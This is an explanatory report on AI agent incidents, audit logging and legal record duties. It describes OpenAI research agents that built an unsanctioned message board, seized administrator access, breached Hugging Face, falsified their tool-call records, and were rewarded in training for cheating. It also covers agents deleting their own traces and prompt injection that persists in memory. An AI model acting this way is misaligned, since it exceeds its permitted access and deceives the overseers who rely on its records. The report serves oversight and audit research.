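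*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give investigators access to them on request. METR had most of the activity logs, but it could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly or question or test the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI also set the period that METR could examine, which ended on 13 July. By 19 July agents had administrator access to the cluster that ran the package service, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the board before it was copied but cannot rule it out.

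It is less clear what happened to the messages on an earlier board. According to METR, OpenAI attested that it had moved to a fresh installation of the package service on 6 July, which erased them. OpenAI's own report says it preserved the old installation's storage on 5 July. Both statements can be true if OpenAI kept a copy, but METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July and no board messages from the ten days before that date.

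Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR could read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. METR's conclusion seems better supported because METR had more relevant evidence, although a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe what caused its behaviour.

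Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR could not read most of this evidence and delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. METR caught several errors in the model's analysis and said it could not exclude deliberate deception. In one case that METR caught, the model's summary failed to make clear that a code change was malicious. An agent had submitted the change to Hugging Face under an innocuous description. Because the analysis ran to more than a thousand pages, METR's researchers expected that they had missed other errors.

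### Records that agents altered

METR found clear evidence in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, that some recorded tool calls did not match what the agent had run. The falsifications it found were small, obvious tests. The agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to deceive an automated scorer rather than people. They wrongly expected the scorer to read the transcripts. METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, but a successful case might not be visible in a transcript.

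OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave METR. The two reports may be discussing different logs or defining "affected" differently. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not address the discrepancy. Until the discrepancy is resolved, outsiders should treat the transcripts as strong evidence of the overall course of events but weaker evidence of any single tool call.

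Three other findings concern records rather than lasting changes to a model. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that in one case the model kept one of its edits out of a project's change history. In controlled tests for *The Perfect Crime* (2026), Qin, Schmotz and colleagues found that nine of ten combinations of model and harness deleted their own traces at least once when asked, and that all ten altered them at least once when this raised their score. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, the digital forensics firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI agents deleted or blocked access to records of their activity on 55 government and institutional websites. The firm could not establish whether the agents intended to hide their activity or were working within the limits of a test.

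The controlled tests are the best evidence that many current agents can alter a trace stored within their reach. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers created the requests and incentives. The Hugging Face case falls between a controlled test and ordinary use. It happened during an evaluation with some safeguards switched off, but the intrusion was real and the false entries were in records that investigators later had to rely on.

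### Warnings that did not stop the runs

OpenAI had evidence of a problem weeks before the intrusion. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation that were using the package service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

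The package service failed on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. Responders then discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance at that time, even though responders had identified the board in June.

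Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. It also says that its current monitoring, which examines agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate itself, after its staff had studied the attack in detail. Hugging Face had a similar problem on a shorter timescale. According to noze, several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody combined them into a serious enough alert.

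The delay was much longer for Services Australia, the agency that administers Australia's Medicare and welfare payments. OpenAI models accessed its systems on 18 June 2026, and the notification came 84 days later, on 10 September. *Yeni Şafak* describes the June activity as a breach of Australian public health service websites that reached public and non-public files. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it was reviewing misaligned activity by its models and notifying organisations when it identified possible effects on their systems.

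A review can find an access in June only if some record of it survives, so missing logs probably don't explain the delay. Either nobody had read the relevant records closely enough, or someone had found the access earlier and the company took time to assess and report it. The two dates don't show which explanation is right, whether the agency's own logs showed the access, or whether anyone there had looked.

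A complete record can be deleted before anyone reads it. If an operator kept agent traces for 30 days, it would have deleted those from 18 June nearly eight weeks before the notification. By the time the affected organisation learned that an agent had been in its systems, there might be no way to reconstruct what the agent had done.

### Changes to the agents themselves

Replit's agent changed a customer's database, and the Services Australia case involved access to another organisation's files. In the Hugging Face case, most of the agents' changes were also to other people's systems, but some were to things the agents themselves used.

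On 26 June the agents gained administrator access to the package service, one of their tools, created new accounts and obtained a plug-in. By 29 June they were using plug-ins to run commands on the service. Nobody had approved the changes, which persisted until responders found them on 5 July, and OpenAI noticed them only because the service had failed. This meets the definition of self-modification if the package service counts as part of the system rather than its surroundings. OpenAI could later date the first administrator access to the minute, so the modification was not strictly unlogged. But for more than a week, the company ran the agents without knowing that they had changed one of their tools.

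The message board served a purpose similar to memory, because agents in later runs read what earlier agents had written and changed their plans in response. On 19 July, agents using a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. A log of the agents' official memory would not have included this, because OpenAI had not provided the board and did not treat it as memory.

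The research model's behaviour also affected its weights, through ordinary training. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it. The grader rewarded the result, and the training program then made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed past runs and found that cheating had increased over the training that contributed to the incident. As with Cursor's Composer, the company's training program made the weight updates, and records of the runs existed. OpenAI had not recognised everything the model was learning from those updates.

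Of these cases, this one comes closest to an unrecorded change of weights, and it involved a research model that OpenAI never released. The agents gained broad access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure on 19 July, but the company's description of that access covers accounts, credentials and network equipment, and includes no change to any model's weights. A handful of incidents can't establish that no deployed model has ever altered its own weights, because companies choose which incidents to publish and may never learn of a change that left no record.

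## Why assurance depends on a record of changes, and what the law requires

An unrecorded change to an AI system may do no harm at all. It is still a problem for anyone who has to vouch for the system, because a test, certificate or approval applies to the version that somebody examined. Suppose an outside firm tests the bank's mortgage assistant in March and finds that it never recommends a product to a customer who is ineligible for it. In June the bank wants to rely on that finding. The reasoning has four steps:

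1. The firm tested the March version, so its finding is about that version.
2. The finding carries over to the June version if the two are identical, or if the bank knows every change since March and has good reason to think that none of them affects the result.
3. If a change could have happened without leaving a record, the bank can't show that the versions are identical and can't list the differences.
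4. The bank therefore has no sound basis for repeating the claim in June, even if the claim is true.

The bank loses its evidence for the claim, whether or not any customer has received bad advice. Assurance means confidence justified by evidence that others can check.

How much assurance a past test gives depends on the number of changes made since. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of breaking the tested property, independently of the others. The chance that the property still holds after n changes is 0.99ⁿ, which is 100% after no changes, 67% after 40 and 2% after 400. The 1% is invented, and real changes differ greatly in risk. But a bank with no reliable count of changes couldn't tell which of these figures applied, however good the March test was.

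*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls one form of this problem configuration drift. Someone can change the system prompt, a filter, the memory or the tools while the model file stays the same, so an audit that was accurate when completed may mislead within days or weeks. The paper proposes that each certificate name the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it is based on, and that it lapse or come up for review when any of these changes materially. Aviation already has a version of this rule, under which an approved organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

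Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no agreement on which changes to an AI system are material. The mortgage assistant shows why this is hard. The certificate would lapse after almost every conversation if every saved note counted, but if none did, the bank could keep its certificate even after the assistant saved an instruction to recommend one mortgage to everybody.

The second step of the argument is also stricter than some claims require. If the assistant has no payment tool and can't edit its harness, an unrecorded note in its memory doesn't weaken the claim that it can't move money. The record only has to cover the parts of the assistant that a claim depends on, though a claim about the quality of the assistant's advice depends on nearly all of them.

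### Objections to the argument

One objection is that logs don't prevent harm. OpenAI's responders knew of the agents' message board before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the evaluations continued. An operator with a limited budget might do more good by blocking dangerous actions than by recording them.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reply in *Auditable Agents* that blocking and recording go together. A program that checks each action before it runs can also log the action with little delay. People also need a record to find out why the program allowed a particular action or who overrode it. This reply is sound, but the objection never really applied to the version argument, which is that a log is necessary for vouching for a system, not that it makes the system safe. A bank could reasonably spend money on prevention first, but it should then claim to know less about its system.

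Another objection is that a log doesn't explain causes, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. Nian and colleagues add that a trace usually shows what each step did but not which earlier information it relied on, so an investigator has to infer the connections. For example, when Claude Code had problems in spring 2026, Anthropic took weeks to work out the effects of its changes, even though it had made all of them itself.

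But investigators need a list of changes to know what to test. The bank could then rerun the March test with each change switched on and off to find which one made the advice worse, even without a theory of how the model works. Relying on an earlier test result requires knowing what has changed since and whether it affected the result, but not a full causal explanation.

The strongest practical objection is that the bank could simply test the assistant again. A new test is better evidence than any log when the question is whether the assistant is safe to use today. An operator can also restore every part of the system to the tested version without finding out what changed. This restores the basis for the claim from then on, if the operator kept a trustworthy copy of every part.

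Fresh tests have three weaknesses as a replacement for a record. First, they are slow and expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that their most limited kind of audit would take weeks to months and cost $300,000 to $600,000. Cursor's Composer can complete a training cycle in about five hours, so a three-week test could span about 100 cycles. Second, fresh tests may miss changes that affect only some users. A tester who opens a new account with the mortgage assistant won't load the notes it has saved about other customers. Third, a test run in June can't establish which version gave a customer bad advice in March.

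Even a fresh test needs some record, because the testers have to know that they examined the version customers use, and the operator has to know whether it changed afterward. Regular testing makes a gap in the log less damaging because less time passes between tests, but it doesn't supply the missing entries.

### The five conditions of auditability

A log can exist and still be no help to an auditor. Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict that an auditor has to reach after an agent has acted. They write it as

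V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is the finding that the action complied with or violated a rule, r is the chain of people and components responsible, and σ is the protection on the record. Each element depends on a different condition. Suppose the mortgage assistant's memory gains the sentence "recommend the five-year fixed rate first".

- **Action recoverability:** the log has to include the write, with enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry that reads only "memory updated" omits the old and new text.
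- **Lifecycle coverage:** the log has to include the retries, refusals, approvals and hand-overs around the action. If the harness refused the note twice and accepted a reworded version, the final write would look routine on its own.
- **Policy checkability:** the log has to contain the facts needed to decide mechanically whether the write broke a stated rule.
- **Responsibility attribution:** an auditor has to be able to follow the write back from the memory tool, through the assistant, to the person whose request started it.
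- **Evidence integrity:** an auditor has to be able to tell whether anyone altered the entry later. Nian and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 3: no protection, storage that only accepts additions, entries linked by hashes, and digitally signed entries that an outsider can verify.

They also define measures for each condition. Two of these show how a long log can be a poor one. The action coverage rate, ACR, is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all. Record fidelity, RF, is the average share of the necessary details that the log preserves for each of those actions. Suppose the assistant wrote to its memory 200 times, and an auditor needs five details about each write: the time, the requester, the old text, the new text and any approval. If the log includes every write but only the time and requester, then

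ACR = 200 / 200 = 1

RF = 2 / 5 = 0.4

Coverage is perfect, but the auditor can't find out what any of the notes said.

The coverage rate is also hard to calculate when changes go unlogged, because it depends on the true number of relevant actions, which can't be found from the log. If another 20 writes reached the memory file by a path that the harness doesn't log, the true rate is 200/220, or about 0.91, but a count from the log alone still gives 1. Nian and colleagues recognise a related problem with the phases of a run. If a phase is missing from the record, it may never have happened, or the system may not have recorded it. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but leave the measurement problem open. METR could estimate the coverage of its transcripts in the Hugging Face case because it could compare them with a second record, the message board.

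### One missing field

The main formal result in *Auditable Agents* concerns the third condition, policy checkability. Let F be the set of details, or fields, that an auditor needs in order to apply a rule π. The auditor can decide the rule from a log L only if the relevant entries, taken together, contain every field in F. If one field is missing from all of them, then

π(L) = ⊥

The symbol ⊥ means undecidable: the auditor can't conclude either that the system complied or that it violated the rule.

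Suppose the bank requires staff approval before the assistant saves any note that changes which mortgage it recommends. To check whether the assistant followed this rule, an auditor needs to know what the note said, when it was saved, and whether and when it was approved. The harness logs the text and time of every write but has no field for approvals. An assistant that always waited for approval could therefore produce the same log as one that never did, and more entries in the same format wouldn't help an auditor distinguish them.

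The bank could add an approval field, which would make the rule decidable for future notes. The field would not fix the old notes, because no later analysis can recover a detail that nobody recorded and that left no trace elsewhere. Signing a log late has the same limit. If the bank signs an unprotected log today, the signature can show that nobody has altered the log since, but not that it was accurate before it was signed.

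Nian and colleagues say this isn't a deep result, and it follows almost directly from their definition of a required field. It is useful in practice because it shows that a designer should start from the rules an auditor will have to apply and then choose the fields. However, an approval missing from the harness's log might survive in an email, and a log that contains every field can still be false. The result also covers only rules that a program can check from recorded facts, such as "approval must come before the write", and not questions such as whether a mortgage recommendation was suitable for a customer.

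Nobody has yet shown how well the whole framework works in an actual audit. Nian and colleagues haven't measured all five conditions on one deployed system, and they offer no guidance on what score is good enough. Their evidence comes from their own tools and from open-source projects, not from commercial deployments. Their scan of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, is directly relevant to self-modification because they found an add-on that instructed the agent to edit its own long-term memory file. They treat this as a threat to evidence integrity because such an edit could change later behaviour without anyone detecting it.

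### How much of the record an auditor sees

A good log gives assurance only to people who can examine it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an outside audit of a leading AI company can support. Auditors get more access to records at each higher level.

| Level | Typical length | Records available to the auditor | What the auditor still has to assume |
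|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The company's written statements, including statements about training; limited internal information about the tested system | The company's statements are accurate |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use, past incidents and release decisions | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
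| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin; continuous monitoring; internal communications about safety | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure; weights and deployment settings; hardware attestation | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

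An AAL-1 auditor can test several versions of a model but relies mostly on the company's account of what has changed, so Brundage and colleagues treat the audit's conclusions as valid for only a short time. At AAL-2, the auditor checks whether the tested model is the one in use, for example by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs. This covers the second step of the version argument, but only at the time of the check. Certificates degrade automatically after a material change only at AAL-3, because auditors at lower levels lack the continuous monitoring needed to learn of the change.

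Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the most capable, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. The levels they recommend for now rely on company statements or samples of logs. Tamper-evident logs throughout a company are part of a level they called infeasible.

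Sampling is a weak check on false entries. METR found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face case. If an auditor drew ten transcripts at random from a large set with that rate, they would have about a 48% chance (0.93¹⁰) of drawing none with falsified calls. The auditor would also have to recognise a falsified entry. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't deceiving anyone, but even an honest company could hand over logs that an agent has altered.

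Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research. Those organisations could gain from more demand for audits, which is a reason for caution about the paper's recommendations. It matters less for the account of what an auditor can conclude at each level, because readers can judge that from the access described.

### The EU AI Act

The broadest legal duty to log AI systems is in the EU AI Act, but it doesn't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must support three purposes:

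- identifying situations that may make the system a risk or result in a substantial modification
- monitoring by the provider after the system goes on sale
- monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system

The version argument appears in the law through the term "substantial modification". As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets out, the Act defines this as a change after the system goes on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. An approval under the Act is therefore based on a description of one system and the changes planned for it.

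This definition doesn't depend on who or what makes the change. A system's unplanned change to its own instructions could qualify as a substantial modification if it affected compliance. A provider could equally argue that it had planned for the assistant to save notes, so an individual note didn't qualify. To decide, an investigator would need to know when the change occurred, what it altered and what the original assessment had allowed. Nian and colleagues' reasoning implies that a log recording only "memory updated" would leave the legal question undecidable.

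Article 12 doesn't list the events that a provider must log to meet these purposes. It sets minimum contents only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Even this list omits the model version. Article 12 also doesn't require hashes, signatures, storage that the system can't write to or any other protection against alteration. Ojewale and colleagues read the article as requiring logs that let regulators verify whether a system operated as intended. That may be its aim, but a provider could meet the literal wording with a log that its own administrators, or an agent with their permissions, could rewrite.

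Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places a similar duty on deployers, with the same minimum. Providers that are financial institutions and must keep records under EU financial law must include the logs in those records.

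Keeping logs for six months would have been enough to preserve the June records in the Services Australia case. Six months may be too short for a lasting change, since a saved note can outlast the log entry that describes it. The requirement to keep logs for an "appropriate" period might oblige a mortgage lender to keep them longer, but the Act doesn't explicitly require a log entry to be kept for as long as the change it describes lasts.

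Because the duty covers only logs "under their control", the record is also divided between parties. The provider might hold the history of the weights while the bank holds the history of the prompts and notes. Each could meet its own duty even if no one could put the full sequence together. Nian and colleagues list as an open research problem how several parties, each with part of a trace, could reach a joint verdict.

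The Act separately requires providers to draw up technical documentation and keep it for ten years. Under Annex IV, the documentation must describe relevant changes "made by the provider" during the system's life. This record lasts much longer than the logs, but Annex IV's wording doesn't cover changes that the system makes to itself.

Whether these rules apply to the mortgage assistant depends on how the bank uses it. Annex III of the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The assistant might fall into that category if it assessed whether a customer could repay a loan, but might not if it only explained mortgage products.

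### New dates and unfinished standards

The EU postponed the high-risk rules before they took effect. The amending law, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It entered into force three days later, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Article 12, which obliges providers to build in logging, will not apply to the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, until 2 December 2027. It will apply to AI systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I from 2 August 2028.

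According to the regulation, compliance had become more burdensome than expected partly because technical standards were prepared late. Standards matter here because Article 12 is so general. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised for the purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. A standard could therefore supply the event types, fields and protections that the article omits.

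Two logging standards are in preparation or close to publication. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system. In June 2026, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* listed it as under publication, in final production steps lasting up to seven weeks. In January, *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, gave 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European edition.

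The other is a European draft, prEN 18229-1, which is directly linked to the AI Act and covers logging as part of a framework for trustworthy AI. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* entry shows that the draft went out for formal comment on 28 May 2026, is due for publication on 30 May 2027, and is still listed as not harmonised. If it is published on time, providers will have about six months before the first Article 12 deadline. Neither standard's published scope mentions tamper evidence or changes that a system makes to itself, but the scope statements are too short to settle what the full texts require.

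### Record duties in the United States

American regulators have had a stricter model for audit trails since 1997, in a narrower field. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies 21 CFR Part 11 to electronic records that its rules require companies to keep, such as the manufacturing record for a batch of medicine. Section 11.10(e) requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of operators' actions that create, modify or delete such records. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as it must keep the record.

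Part 11 also comes closer to tamper evidence than Article 12 does. Section 11.10(a) requires companies to validate their systems, including the "ability to discern invalid or altered records". The regulation doesn't specify a method or require an outside witness. In guidance from 2003, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing some of these requirements, including the one for audit trails, but companies still had to follow the record rules elsewhere in its regulations.

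Part 11's audit trail mainly protects regulated records and covers the software that handles them less fully. If an AI agent at a drug company changed a batch record, the rule's purpose would plainly cover the change, even though its wording refers to operators. If the agent saved an instruction to its own memory that changed how it handled the next hundred batches, the memory file might not be a regulated record. Section 11.10(k) requires an audit trail for changes to system documentation. That would help with a planned release, but an agent's unplanned change wouldn't normally appear in the documentation.

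State laws on frontier AI deal mainly with how developers manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It also requires a new transparency report by the time a developer deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law contains no general duty to log events or protect logs against alteration.

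New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep records of their safety tests for as long as a model was in use, plus five years, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The state later amended the act to follow California's law more closely, so the final duties may differ from the 2025 wording. A duty to preserve test results would help an auditor establish what the developer tested, but not what had changed since.

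California's incident rule comes closest to covering a system that hides its own changes. Developers must report when a model uses deceptive techniques against them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A bank's assistant that changed its own notes about mortgages would almost certainly fall below that threshold. An altered log could be part of a reportable incident. Developers generally have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but the law doesn't require the kind of record that would make discovery likely.

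## What is recorded, and how inputs are monitored

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it mostly leaves the choice of events to the provider. A bank that wants to account for every change to its mortgage assistant has to choose which events to record, decide which program reports each one, and make sure nothing can bypass that program. The bank also has to monitor what the assistant reads, because text from a customer or a web page can end up in the assistant's memory.

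### A changed prompt, from event to entry

Suppose an engineer edits the assistant's system prompt one evening in June so that it mentions five-year fixed rates first. The engineer submits the new template to the configuration manager, the program that delivers settings to the serving software. The change reaches the log in four steps:

1. The configuration manager checks the engineer's permission and installs the template.
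2. An emitter, a small piece of code attached to the configuration manager, reports the change as a structured event.
3. The recorder adds a hash that links the event to the previous entry.
4. The store appends the entry and refuses any request to alter an earlier one.

Ojewale and colleagues propose emitters for every stage of a model's life, including the decisions people make about it.

| Stage | Who or what reports the event | Examples of event types |
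|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Training software, experiment trackers | FineTuneStart, Evaluation, CheckpointSaved |
| Deployment | Release pipeline, model registry, configuration manager | DeploymentCompleted, RolloutChanged, ServingConfigChanged |
| Operation | Software that passes requests to the model, safety filters | InferenceRequestMetadata, GuardrailTriggered, DriftDetected, IncidentOpened |
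| Human decisions | The responsible person, through a form or command | Approval, RiskWaiver, Attestation |

A RiskWaiver records permission to depart from a usual control, and an Attestation records a person's statement that something is so, for example that the bank has a licence for its training data. All events share the same core fields. With invented values, the record of the changed prompt might look like this:

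| Field | Example value |
|---|---|
| event_id | evt-20481 |
| timestamp | 2026-06-03T17:42:10+01:00 |
| system | mortgage-assistant-config |
| actor | j.okafor, engineer |
| event_type | ServingConfigChanged |
| model_id | mortgage-model-v7 |
| dataset_id | (empty, because the change used no training data) |
| deployment_id | web-and-app-production |
| details | template "main"; old version 31, hash 8c1e…; new version 32, hash b70a…; reason "summer campaign"; approval evt-20466 |
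| prev_hash | 4fd2… |
| curr_hash | a913… |
| sig (optional) | digital signature of the configuration manager |

The core schema doesn't specify the contents of the "details" field, which holds most of what an auditor would want, so an entry whose details read only "prompt updated" would be valid. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding sector-specific profiles, which could, for instance, require an Approval event before any DeploymentCompleted event. The bank could write a profile that also requires the old version, the new version and an approval number for every prompt change. The hashes identify the two templates but don't contain them, so the bank must keep both texts elsewhere, such as in version control.

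Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that existing software can emit such events. It attaches to a common training program and to the software that serves a model, and it includes a command that staff can use to record approvals. They leave the question of how auditors would use the records in practice to future work.

These event types cover a model's lifecycle better than an agent's day-to-day operation. Nian and colleagues point out that the list includes the start of fine-tuning but not tool actions or retries. If the assistant itself saved the note "mention five-year fixed rates first", customers could get the same advice as after the engineer's edit, but no standard event type would cover the note.

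Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose records that would. They treat the harness as software that moves information between four places: the text in front of the model, the transcript of the session, the long-term memory and the outside world. They define eight kinds of transfer between these places and want a record of each:

- **observation:** a document or tool result enters the conversation
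- **context assembly:** the harness loads instruction files, tool descriptions and saved notes
- **compaction:** the harness shortens a long conversation
- **memory write:** the harness saves a note
- **consolidation:** the harness merges or rewrites saved notes
- **action:** a tool changes something outside the agent
- **rollback:** the harness restores an earlier state
- **delegation:** one agent passes a task to another

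The record of a memory write lists the writer, the pieces of text the note came from, the trust level the memory bank assigns to their source, and the result of any check. These fields would let a reviewer trace a note back to the original message or web page.

### Where the recorder has to sit

Shah and Kathrotia use harness code to write the records because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. An assistant's statement that it saved a note is also model output, so it doesn't independently confirm the save. Replit's agent showed that such statements can be badly wrong.

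The assistant must also lack permission to change the recorder, its settings or the stored log. Otherwise it could use its file-editing permission to alter the evidence. Shah and Kathrotia assume that an attacker cannot modify the harness, and they exclude a compromised harness from the scope of their design. That assumption fails for a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own harness. Such a system needs a recorder that runs as a separate program under its own account, preferably on another machine. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes this arrangement for authorising and logging tool calls, with the rules and keys kept off the machine that runs the agent.

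A protected recorder can still miss a note that reaches the memory file by another path, such as a command line. Giving only the memory service permission to write to the file prevents this. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) applies the same idea to tools by putting a gateway between agents and all tool servers. The gateway logs each call, the decision to allow or refuse it, and an identifier that links it to the rest of the run. It also stores a hash of each tool's approved description, which would help the bank notice if a supplier later changed the description. The network has to block direct connections to the tools so that agents can't bypass the gateway.

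*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that checks inside the agent software may miss some of the routes by which a tool can act. Controls on processes and files cover some of those routes, but the operating system has less context. It may record only that a process wrote 212 bytes to the memory file at 14:03, whereas the harness can record which customer was talking and what she had asked. The bank could keep both records and compare them to find writes that bypassed the harness.

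Even this fails if nobody realises that a store works as memory, as happened with the message board that OpenAI's agents set up. Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged side channels among the problems their design does not solve.

Each change to a note can be logged in two entries, one for the attempt before the note is saved and one for the result afterward. With only the later entry, a crash just after the save leaves the change unrecorded, and with only the earlier one, the log may describe a change that never happened. With both, a reviewer who finds an attempt without a result knows to check whether the note was saved.

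### The Aegis measurements

A recorder that every action must pass through will slow the system down. Nian and colleagues report measurements from their program Aegis, which intercepts tool calls before they run. It extracts the text in each call, scans it for signs of danger and applies the operator's rules. Then it allows the call, blocks it or holds it for human review, and writes a signed record of the decision.

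Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis's median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the bank's customers wouldn't notice. Writing the record is probably a small part of the delay. Shah and Kathrotia timed a recorder that made only simple checks, without scanning content or calling a model, and its median delays ranged from 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, roughly a hundredth of Aegis's or less.

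Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The perfect score on attacks is weak evidence. The researchers chose the attacks, so the score doesn't show how often Aegis would stop attackers who choose their own and can study the defence first. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, a program that missed 6% of all attacks would still have about a 5% chance (0.94⁴⁸) of blocking all 48.

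The false alarm rate matters more at a realistic scale. If the mortgage assistant made 10,000 tool calls a day and one of them was an attack, staff would have to find it among about 120 false alarms. Because Aegis monitors only the calls that pass through it, neither figure measures whether its log is complete.

### If logging fails

Recorders crash and disks fill up, so an operator has to decide in advance whether the system may act when it cannot log. NIST's catalogue of security controls leaves this decision to the organisation. csf.tools' *AU-5* reprints the relevant control, which requires an alert to named staff within a set time, followed by any further actions the organisation has chosen. csf.tools' *03.03.04*, a related NIST requirement, lists three responses: overwriting the oldest records, shutting the system down and ceasing to generate records. NIST's guidance, in the copy published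 by Open Security Architecture, also lets an organisation do nothing after the alert.

Suppose the mortgage assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day and its logging is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If the assistant stops whenever logging fails, about 3,650 conversations a year go unanswered, and anyone who can overload the log can shut the assistant down.

If the assistant carries on, those customers get answers, but the bank can't reconstruct the advice if one complains. Any of the unrecorded conversations could also have changed a saved note, so even after the nine hours, the bank can't list the changes since its last test until it has compared the whole memory with a trusted copy. An attacker who can disable the log could also use the gap to act without being recorded.

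Tarleton State University's *AU-5* allows a system to free space by overwriting old records or to shut down automatically. Overwriting can be the worst choice for an AI system with a memory, because the oldest entry may be the only explanation of a note that still shapes the assistant's answers.

NIST also provides for responses between a full shutdown and normal operation. myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure* gives a version of the control that allows a partial shutdown or a degraded mode with limited functions, unless another way of logging is available. *AU-5 Response to Audit Logging Process Failures* reproduces another version, in which the system delays or rejects network traffic that its log has no room for.

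A degraded mode suits the mortgage assistant well. While logging was down, the assistant could keep answering questions, but the harness would make its memory, prompts and tools read-only. The bank would have no record of the advice given in that time, but its last test results would still apply because nothing lasting in the system would have changed.

A buffer can shorten the outage. *Governed MCP* (2026), a design that puts tool checks in the core of the operating system, keeps about 30,000 records in a 4-megabyte buffer before moving the oldest to storage. If each of the bank's conversations produced 20 records, a buffer that size would last about three and a half hours. A crash could destroy any records not yet moved to storage, as resets did in the Hugging Face case.

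### How an input becomes a lasting change

An input can change text that the harness will load later, though it cannot change the model's weights during ordinary inference. Suppose a customer uploads a letter from another lender, and the letter contains a sentence written to make AI assistants favour that lender. The harness places the letter in the conversation, where the model may treat the sentence as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. If the model then uses the memory tool to save the sentence as a preference, the harness will write it to the customer's notes. Every step uses a normal function and a valid permission, and at the customer's next visit the assistant loads the note without the letter that would explain it.

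Zou, Dong and colleagues demonstrated this kind of persistence in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (2026), which Shah and Kathrotia cite. A web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the instructions it contained, and later recalled them on other websites.

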